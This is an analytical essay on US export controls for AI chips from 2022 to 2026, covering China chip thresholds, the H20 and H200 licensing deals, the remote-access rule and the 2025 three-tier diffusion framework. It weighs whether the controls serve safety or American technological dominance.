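The October 2022 rule defined an advanced chip by two measures. The first is a performance score, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it works with. The second is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second.

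Nvidia's A100, which many leading laboratories were then using to train their models, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Both figures were just high enough to bring the chip under the controls.

Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between its chips. The A800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer, much faster H100. Connection speed matters because the thousands of chips training a large model have to keep sharing results, but clever engineering can hide much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

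In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection limit and added a limit on density, meaning the score divided by the chip's area. Without the density limit, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and packed them side by side. Chips of moderate density now needed a licence at a score of 2,400, and those with a density of 3.2 or more needed one at 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

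Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to stay within the export limits but still let China do AI, she would restrict that chip too the next day. Nvidia's H20 went on sale anyway and stayed legal to sell to China for the rest of Biden's term. It was slow at arithmetic, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models.

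An observer can look for evidence of the motive in how the permitted level of chip performance changes over time. If officials want to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, such as designing a pathogen, the level should fall, or at least not rise, because developers need less computation each year to get the same ability. If officials want to keep a rival a fixed distance behind, the level should rise whenever their own companies release something better.

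In 2022 nobody could have told the two motives apart. The A100 was close to the American frontier and was also used for the most capable models, so a limit set just below it suited either purpose. Keeping the limit fixed afterwards is also ambiguous. It may reflect a fixed danger, or it may reflect Sullivan's policy, since the American lead grows as American chips improve and the limit stays the same. The table shows how the gap changed, using scores calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

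| Period | Best Nvidia chip for Chinese buyers | Score | Chip for American buyers | Score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, before the revision | H800 (slower connections) | 15,800 | H100 | 15,800 | 1 |
| 2024 | H20 | 2,400 | H200 | 15,800 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | H20 | 2,400 | Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 15 |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 | Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | 2 |

In January 2026 the Bureau raised the score limit for chips it would consider allowing to be sold to China to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, even though a given amount of computation had become more useful since then. Its examples of chips that now qualified were Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the limit again tracked an existing product, and US policy had returned to the sliding scale.

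An export limit that moves as chips improve doesn't prove a dominance motive, because some dangers depend on how two countries' capabilities compare. A country that fears missiles, for example, needs defences better than the missiles. An official who cared only about preventing an attack might therefore want to keep China's army a generation behind. That reasoning fits the military grounds given in 2022, but not engineered diseases or uncontrollable AI, which would be as bad for Americans however far ahead Nvidia was.

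### Memory and chip factories

In December 2024, near the end of Biden's term, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the very fast stacked memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, and added new controls on the machines that make chips. It said one aim of these changes was "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in countries of concern.

The rivalry had clearly changed by this point. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone that contained an advanced Chinese-made processor, and by 2024 it was selling AI chips to customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best. A ban on selling chips to China doesn't work if China can make the same chips at home, so anyone who wanted the earlier limits to work, whether for safety or dominance, had to care about Huawei's progress. This tightening is therefore what we would expect under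 either motive, and its date is not evidence for one over the other.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are less precisely targeted than controls on the chips themselves. An AI chip is mainly good for AI, but a machine that makes advanced chips can also make them for phones, cars and hospital scanners. The Bureau acknowledged in 2022 that this equipment held "great commercial promise" in health care, communications and transport. Restricting it holds back a whole industry to reach one product. The 2022 rule also treated factories in China differently depending on who owned them. The Bureau could judge equipment applications case by case for factories whose parent companies were American or from friendly countries, but it presumed refusal for Chinese-owned ones. That difference may reflect trust in the owners, or a wish to hold back Chinese companies in particular.

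### The H20 and the trade talks

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a model that matched some of the best American ones on difficult reasoning problems, and Chinese companies had rushed to buy H20s to run it. DeepSeek's success made Chinese AI both more capable of harm and more competitive, so an observer could learn very little from this decision about whether the motive was safety or dominance.

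The next decision revealed more about the government's motives. In July, after Nvidia had written off about $4.5 billion because of the restriction, the government told the company it could resume sales of the H20. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and American and Chinese negotiators had agreed on a truce in London in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the H20 decision to the magnets, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American negotiators had used the restriction in the talks. The H20 was the same chip as in April, China's army was no less dangerous, and Chinese AI companies had not fallen behind.

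By the price test, then, the administration exchanged a restriction for an unrelated concession, and it did something similar that autumn. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, and the Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension from 10 November. China paused new rare-earth restrictions under the same truce. Subsidiaries treated as too dangerous to supply in September were therefore acceptable in November, although their owners had not changed.

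Trade bargaining can still serve safety indirectly. American weapons also need rare-earth magnets, and a government might reasonably judge that losing them was a bigger threat than letting China have a second-rate chip. The H20 would then be weak evidence of motive, since the concession the US got for it was partly about defence. But officials still did not consider the chip too dangerous to bargain over, even though they had presented it as a matter of national security in April.

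### What a revenue share reveals

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. The Commerce Department began issuing the licences only after the two men met.

An H20 chip would be just as useful for designing a missile whether or not Nvidia gave the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the arrangement gave the government a reason to approve sales that it ought to refuse.

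Allowing H20 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue counts against a strong version of the dominance motive as well as the safety motive. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion worth of H20s in a year and the government collects 15 percent, or $1.5 billion. If officials agreed because of the money, they must have thought the chips would do less than $1.5 billion of damage to American safety and the American lead combined. Someone who believed those chips might decide a race for the most important technology of the century would have refused the offer.

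The money is also an unconvincing explanation. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $1.5 billion would cover less than two hours of its spending. It seems more likely that officials had already decided the H20 was harmless, or even useful to the United States, and that the president charged for permission because he could. He expects companies to pay for many kinds of government favour. If so, the payment is evidence of how one president bargains, and the motive for allowing the sale has to be inferred from the reasons for thinking it was a good idea.

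In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's score is more than six times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review if the seller could certify that a list of conditions was met.

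Some of the conditions look like safety measures. The buyer can't be a forbidden military user, and it must check who its customers are and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. These conditions address misuse, at least if Chinese companies comply and American officials can find out when they don't.

Other conditions have little to do with misuse. Sales to China can't delay any American customer's order, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If US customers have received 600,000 H200s, Chinese buyers can have 300,000. That limit doubles if US customers receive another 600,000, although the second 300,000 chips are as dangerous as the first. The Bureau stated a dominance motive as clearly as Sullivan did when it explained that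 it wanted China's computing capabilities to "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" and opened the rule with the need for American "technological superiority".

The looser policy covers only chips exported from the United States. An H200 shipped directly from a foreign warehouse to Shanghai still faces a presumption of refusal, even if the buyer is the same. The Bureau requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, which would explain why chips made in Taiwan go through the United States first. But that route also takes them through American customs, where the government can collect its 25 percent as a tariff. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre company Introl, lists the tariff alongside the other conditions. The tariff also avoids a legal problem with the H20 deal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on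 exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Trump administration officials argued that such sales help the United States. Lutnick said in July 2025 that America should sell China enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips at home. He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

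The argument is that programmers write AI software for the chips they have, and most of it runs on Nvidia's tools. If Washington cuts off Chinese programmers, they will rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, and the money they would have paid Nvidia will fund Huawei's research. Huawei will then improve its chips and start selling them to the rest of the world. If China instead keeps buying slightly old American chips, Huawei loses its best customers, Nvidia can spend the revenue on better products, and Washington keeps a supply it could cut off in a crisis. By the end of 2025, officials could add that Huawei was already selling large systems of comparable power, so refusing to sell China the H200 would deny it little.

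This argument is openly about dominance, yet it recommends a looser restriction. That complicates the rivalry-response test, which assumes that someone seeking an advantage will tighten restrictions when a rival improves. Whether they do depends on which market they want to dominate. An official who wants American companies to have the best AI models will tighten, because Chinese developers are short of chips, but one who wants American companies to dominate the chip market may allow more sales as Huawei improves.

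Critics reply that sales won't keep China dependent on American chips, because Beijing has been trying for years to replace foreign chips with its own and has even discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's. It will probably buy whatever American chips it needs until Huawei's are good enough and then stop. In the meantime, each chip helps Chinese laboratories where they are weakest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In July 2025 a group of national security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the administration to reverse the H20 decision for this reason.

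The disagreement is mostly about whether a Chinese company that buys an H200 buys one fewer Huawei chip. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, then Nvidia's sales add to China's total supply without reducing Huawei's sales. That seems to have been roughly the situation in 2025, when Huawei's sales were limited by how many chips it could produce. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines were a large part of the reason for that limit, so the better those controls work, the weaker the officials' argument for selling chips becomes. If Chinese factories catch up, that argument will get stronger, although less of the Chinese market will be left to keep.

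The safety version of the argument is weaker but has some merit. Because Washington can cut off the supply of chips, it has some influence over what Chinese companies do with AI, and it could offer continued access in exchange for inspections or safety testing. However, the January 2026 rule requires only security and customer checks from buyers and does not require them to test their models.

### Renting chips abroad

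Chinese companies can still rent access to chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So a Malaysian data centre could buy Nvidia's chips and let a company in Shanghai train models on them. In May 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to acquire the chips, whatever country they were in, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The subsidiaries could still rent access to them.

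*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau's stated fears include better weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". All but the last, which is partly a commercial worry, are dangers in the ordinary sense.

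The limit is a combined performance score of 12 million, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says applies across linked data centres as well as within one. This makes it a better measure of danger than the earlier limits on single chips, because what a developer can train depends on total computing power. Twelve million is about 760 H200s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, so they would take roughly ten years to reach the 10²⁶ that American officials used in 2025 to define the frontier. An official worried only about frontier training could have set the limit much higher. But a low limit might also reflect caution, because companies could split their work among unlinked data centres, and running a dangerous model takes far fewer chips than training one.

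The Bureau exempted recommendation systems, which choose the products and videos that people see on shopping and social media sites, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This is good evidence against a plan to hold back Chinese companies in general. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, competes with Meta and Google largely on the quality of its recommendations, and a government seeking commercial advantage would have wanted to make them worse. But the exemption also benefits Nvidia and the data centres that serve companies like ByteDance, so it could be partly a concession to them. It may also be hard to enforce, since the same chips can be used to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

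The second exemption favours American companies. The rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need this licence if their suppliers file reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can expand more easily than a Malaysian one. There is a safety reason for this, because American courts and regulators can punish an American company more easily. The exemption also doesn't free anyone from the separate limit on renting to Chinese customers. But the Bureau could have offered the same exemption to any company that accepted audits, rather than only to American companies.

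The controls also apply only to foreign data centres. They don't obviously stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Virginia, because delivering a chip there isn't an export. Officials may believe they can monitor data centres in Virginia. If so, their concern is unmonitored computing, and a well-inspected data centre in Malaysia should be acceptable too. The Bureau plans to judge applications case by case, so it could approve such a data centre. Its first few decisions will be better evidence of its motives than the text of the rule.

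The American policies are now an odd combination from a safety point of view. Someone who rents out a chip can monitor its use and switch it off, but someone who sells it can't. Yet the government made it easier to sell H200s to buyers in China in January 2026, and harder to rent them out abroad in November. Both still need licences, so the two rules don't contradict each other, but a government worried about misuse would more naturally have started by restricting sales and allowing supervised rental. Revenue explains the order better, since the Treasury gets a quarter of the price of an H200 that passes through American customs and nothing from one that a Malaysian company rents out.

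### Why the rule came in November

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in the week before the remote-access rule came out, over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Neither the danger from AI nor the rivalry with China had changed much that week.

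The idea of a remote access rule was older than the Megaspeed scandal. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, as Introl reports, and lawyers had long expected a rule. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials under attack want to look as if they are doing something, which is a third motive besides safety and dominance. It doesn't make the rule a bad one. Officials may also have learned from the scandal that more chips were leaking to China than they had believed, which would count as a change in the apparent danger.

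In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department seemed unusually keen to point out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The Treasury handles much of the economic negotiation with China, while the National Security Council is responsible for assessing threats, so their joint authorship doesn't reveal which aim came first, though it does suggest that the departments disagreed.

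Under the same rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, which are an instrument of trade policy. The Bureau could also tighten licensing for those countries or bar individual companies from buying chips. The threat is reasonable, because a government worried about smuggling needs some way to make other governments care about it. But Washington could easily use it in a trade dispute that has nothing to do with chips, and Malaysia could reasonably expect that after the H20 episode.

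### Congress takes the chips off the table

Congress has been trying to limit the president's freedom to bargain with chip exports. Faisal reports that two other export-control bills are to join the AI OVERWATCH Act in the annual defence bill, which had not become law as of 5 December 2026. The president can currently decide to sell Blackwell chips to China in return for magnets, money or anything else, but the bill would prevent him from doing so for at least 18 months after it passed.

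On the price test, this looks like the behaviour of people who believe the chips matter, but it doesn't show whether they fear misuse or losing the lead. The companies evidently think the bill would hurt their business. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, and Senator Warren demanded an assurance that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

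The length of the ban is more informative. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so Blackwell would no longer be its best product when an 18-month ban ended. But a Blackwell chip would be no less dangerous by then, and might be more dangerous as developers learned to do more with it. If Congress let the ban expire, it would be following the old sliding scale, which lets China have chips that Americans have moved on from. Renewing the ban on the same chips would strengthen the case for a safety motive.

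### Beijing's reading and Washington's defence

The Chinese government has never accepted the stated grounds for the controls. The day after the October 2022 rule, its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", and in December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Lamb (2022), writing in Chinese state media but in his own name, saw a Cold War mentality in the US National Security Strategy of October 2022.

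The best evidence for Beijing's view that the controls aim at dominance comes from the US government's own words and actions. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, Raimondo said that America would not let China catch up, and the Bureau wrote "technological superiority" into the H200 rule. The American armed forces use the same kinds of chips in their weapons, and no American government has offered to limit them in return. In 2022, American officials said that advanced chips help China to design nuclear weapons. Three years later they agreed to allow sales of a chip more than three times as powerful as the A100 in return for a quarter of the sale price, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt the earlier explanation.

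The American defence of the controls starts with China's military. Public tender records show that Chinese military institutes have bought restricted Nvidia chips, though in small batches, and China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. China's own policy is to share civilian technology with its armed forces, which weakens its objection when other countries respond to that policy. The controls also leave most trade alone. Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that such measures were not meant to win a competitive economic advantage, and Sullivan said the same month that they were not a technology blockade. Washington had much blunter tools if it wanted to cripple China's economy, and it continued to let China buy the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines.

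The sale of the H200 also does not prove that the grounds given in 2022 were false. A different president made that decision, with different advisers, and Biden's officials never charged for a licence. A mixture of military fear and a wish to stay ahead best explains Biden's controls, though the public record can't establish how much each mattered. Under Trump, trade bargaining explains the timing of the H20 and affiliates decisions better than either motive does, and the conditions on H200 sales protect American supply and superiority more carefully than they guard against misuse.

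Beijing can argue that China could adopt strict AI safety laws or invite inspectors into its laboratories and still be subject to the controls, and this part of its case is hard to answer. The controls apply to countries under an American arms embargo, and China has been under one since Beijing suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. American officials might reply that no inspector could verify that civilian chips don't reach the military, but they have not said what evidence would change their minds. An individual Chinese company can qualify for H200s by screening its customers and securing its building, but its government has no equivalent way to qualify.

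## The 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers of chip access

China is a rival with a large army, so almost any restriction on it fits both a safety motive and a dominance motive. An observer should be able to learn more about the motive from a restriction on Portugal. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips Portugal and most other countries could import, although few of them had any prospect of overtaking the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

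### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites both safety and dominance as reasons for the rule. The Bureau warned that better AI models could help people without expert training to make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also wrote that national security required the United States to keep its lead in AI.

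The top tier consisted of 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier contained China, Russia and the other places that already faced a near-total ban. The middle tier contained all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. De La Feld (2025) puts the number of restricted countries at more than 120.

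The Bureau set the middle tier's limits in total processing power, adding up the performance scores of all the chips a buyer or country received. It used the same score in its controls on China. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, which gives these rough equivalents.

| Limit for the middle tier | Total score | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
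| Ordinary licensed imports, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave Washington assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country cap was a three-year total, and newer chips would have used it up faster. About 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s would have reached it.

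Data-centre companies were exempt from the country cap if they were approved as a "validated end user". A company from the middle tier needed a separate approval for each country. A company from the United States or an allied country could get one approval covering most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have needed at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in a middle-tier country such as Poland.

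The rule also included the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. The controls applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. American and allied companies could store such weights in middle-tier countries under tight security, but the Bureau would by default refuse applications to send them to middle-tier companies. The rule exempted open-weight models, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. It put no new limits on using models over the internet.

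### Locks, guards and open weights

A safety motive easily explains the security standards. An approved data centre would have needed round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm, and no windows in the server rooms. Its owner would also have had to vet staff, keep model weights on dedicated machines, and limit how fast data could flow out of any connection to them. Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them anywhere, and whoever holds them can more easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The Bureau gave the example of a terrorist organisation gaining permanent access to all of a model's capabilities.

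But someone who only wanted to protect trade secrets would have written similar standards. The Bureau called weights "valuable intellectual property", and a Chinese company that stole them could catch up very quickly. The standards also came largely from the US government's programme for cloud providers, and only assessors accredited under that programme could certify a data centre. The biggest American cloud companies already sold services certified under it, so their foreign competitors would have had more work to do to meet the standards.

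An American developer that stored its weights in Virginia would have faced none of these requirements, although spies could steal them there too. This looks like unequal treatment of the same danger. But the Bureau regulates exports, and storing weights in the United States isn't an export, so the difference may reflect the limits of its powers rather than its motives.

Approved companies also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from China. Such equipment could contain backdoors for Chinese intelligence, which is a good safety reason to keep it away from model weights. But the requirement covered a company's whole supply chain, not just the machines that held weights, so Huawei would also have lost foreign customers.

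The exemption for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with a fear of terrorists. A developer could have published the weights of a very dangerous model for anyone to download, but would have needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a bank in Warsaw. The Bureau replied that nobody was known to have trained an open model with more than 10²⁶ operations, that open models helped safety researchers and small companies, and that the government would keep watching the risks. That was a reasonable answer in January 2025, though the exemption set no upper limit on training compute.

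The exemption doesn't obviously suit a dominance motive either, since Chinese companies can download open models too. Some people do think open models help America stay ahead. Winter-Levy quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted free American models to spread and bring "American and Western AI to absolute global dominance". But it seems more likely that the exemption was routine, because the Bureau said it was following its general practice, and American export rules mostly don't cover published information.

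### Half the computing power at home

A dominance motive is the easiest explanation for the location shares. A government that wants its country to host the world's leading AI industry has an obvious reason to limit how much of that industry moves abroad. But the Bureau thought American companies might need foreign data centres to keep their lead, so it didn't want to stop them from building abroad altogether. The shares look like a compromise between staying ahead by keeping the industry at home and staying ahead by letting it expand abroad.

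There is also a safety case for the limits. Winter-Levy, writing a month before the rule came out, describes the fear that a foreign government could steal weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. The limit of 7 percent per country would have reduced the damage from any one seizure. Winter-Levy also reports the argument that if three or four countries are racing to build the most powerful AI instead of two, each has less time for testing and precautions.

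Both arguments support the limits on middle-tier countries much better than the requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home. The Bureau had judged Canada and Norway to be low-risk. Moving a server from Ohio to Ontario adds little danger of theft or seizure, and it doesn't create a new competitor if an American company still owns the server. The rule also let a Canadian company keep all its machines in Canada, where Washington would have found them just as hard to shut down. This weakens another possible explanation, that officials may have wanted to be able to shut down American companies' machines quickly in an emergency. The requirement is stronger evidence of a dominance motive than any other clause in the rule.

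### One generation behind

The Bureau said it had set the limits for approved middle-tier companies about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the computing power that the most advanced models would need. The limits therefore rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. If officials had wanted to keep a fixed danger out of reach, they would have had no reason to raise them. Even the first limit allowed 40,000 H100s, which could do 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks at 40 percent of their top speed. The Bureau expected models trained with that many operations to be much more useful for building weapons. To prevent such training, it relied on a separate clause that forbade approved companies to train these models in middle-tier countries or for customers from them.

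This is the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had abandoned for China, now applied to mostly friendly countries. But a moving limit can serve safety if people use the delay to prepare. The Bureau hoped the delay would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks" of each generation of models, and time to develop protections before the largest clusters of chips spread around the world.

That is a version of the lead-as-safety argument, so the relevant evidence is how the United States would have used its extra year. The rule required nothing of American developers who built the same models at home. An earlier order by President Biden had required them to report large training runs and safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it on 20 January, a few days after the rule came out. The caps would then have given the United States more time, but no federal law required anyone to use it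 for safety.

### Ireland and Portugal

The rule put Ireland, which has never joined NATO, in the top tier and Portugal, a founding member of the alliance, in the middle tier. Finland and Estonia are both NATO members that border Russia, but the rule capped chip exports to Estonia and not to Finland. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, count only ten EU members in the top tier and note that every country admitted to the EU since 2004 was in the middle tier.

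The first of the Bureau's two criteria for the top tier was that a government had taken measures to keep chips and models from reaching unauthorized users. This is a safety criterion. EU countries could differ on it because they share an export control law but each enforces it separately. Estonian officials, for example, might be worse than Finnish ones at catching smugglers. But the rule contained no assessment of individual countries, so outsiders couldn't check how the Bureau had applied the criterion.

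The second criterion was an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. That criterion has little to do with whether chips would be safe, since a country with excellent security but no AI companies would fail it.

The United States also needed help from some top-tier governments to enforce its controls on China, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Chipmaking might even explain Ireland's place in the top tier, since Intel has a large chip factory there. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the tiers sorted countries by their alliances and place in the supply chain, not by demonstrated risk. The pairs of countries mostly support this, although alliances and risk overlap, since a close ally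 is also less likely to pass chips to China.

Within the middle tier, the rule gave Luxembourg the same cap as India. An equal cap makes some sense if officials feared a single huge cluster of chips, which would be as dangerous in Luxembourg as in India. It makes less sense as a precaution against smuggling, because a country's smuggling record should then have affected its cap, and it looks absurd as a way of sharing out a useful product.

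### How a country could move up

A middle-tier government could double its country's cap by promising to protect the chips. *Not such close allies US restricts AI chip exports to Poland* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reports that the White House said the increase would depend on policies for export controls, technology security and clean energy. Clean energy policies would not help keep the chips safe, as the other two would, so that condition looks more like a concession the US wanted in return for the higher cap.

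The rule described no procedure for joining the top tier. Poland asked for the reasons behind its placement, and deputy minister Standerski said the outgoing administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason". Without a reason, Poland could lobby for promotion but couldn't fix whatever had kept it out of the top tier. GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions* also reports that Standerski saw "a big chance" of promotion after talks with the new administration, and that Poland's deputy prime minister had raised the matter with Vice President Vance.

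Companies had a clearer route, since the rule listed the security standards an approved operator had to meet, though approval also depended on an arrangement between the two governments. But even a perfectly secure Polish data centre would have stayed a generation behind, and it could not have trained a model above the threshold. If officials had feared only theft and smuggling, perfect security should have been enough, so they must have been worried about something else, perhaps what the Poles might build. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that capped countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

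Either a desire for dominance or a fear of a race with too many competitors would explain this limit. American opposition to French nuclear weapons was ambiguous for much the same reason. The rule did not offer to let middle-tier countries train frontier models under joint supervision. Such an offer would have helped distinguish the two motives, because it would have eased the safety worry while giving up some of the American lead.

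### Objections and the official defence

The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers complained of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". These divisions were a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one, because goods cross most borders inside the EU without customs checks, so a smuggler in a capped country could look for a seller in an uncapped one.

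Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, took the placement as a sign that his country was not among "the most trusted by the United States", according to a translation published by Small Wars Journal. Winter-Levy had anticipated this reaction. An industry source told him that country caps would work as a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each government.

Industry experts warned that countries facing caps on U.S. chips might turn to Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). That would hurt American sales, and also safety if Chinese suppliers imposed fewer security conditions. But the threat wasn't immediate, because Huawei still didn't have enough chips for China.

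eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* reports that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". Nvidia stood to lose sales, so its opposition is weak evidence of why officials wrote the rule. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the United States and the EU could "win the tech race" only together. It accepted dominance as a goal and wanted more of Europe to share in it.

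The White House defended the rule with both motives in a single sentence, saying it wanted to "ensure that US technology undergirds global AI use" and to stop adversaries from easily abusing advanced AI, Brussels Signal reports. The Bureau argued more specifically that a rule aimed only at China would always have loopholes, because Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they couldn't import directly.

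Evasion is a strong argument for requiring licences everywhere, since officials can't catch a front company if they never see the sale. It is a weaker argument for a cap, because once Portugal had reached its limit, the Bureau would have refused a large order from an honest Portuguese hospital as well as one from a smuggler, unless the hospital used an approved data centre. The exemption for small orders would have softened this, and most ordinary users would never have noticed the rule.

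### The repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Its head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that at least part of the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 7 August 2026. An instruction not to enforce a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal, so capped countries kept some reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

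The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie point out that the department did not discuss the dangers the rule was supposed to prevent. Those dangers had not shrunk since January. DeepSeek's R1 had come out in the meantime, which gave officials a reason to doubt that limits on chips worked, but the department did not base its argument on that.

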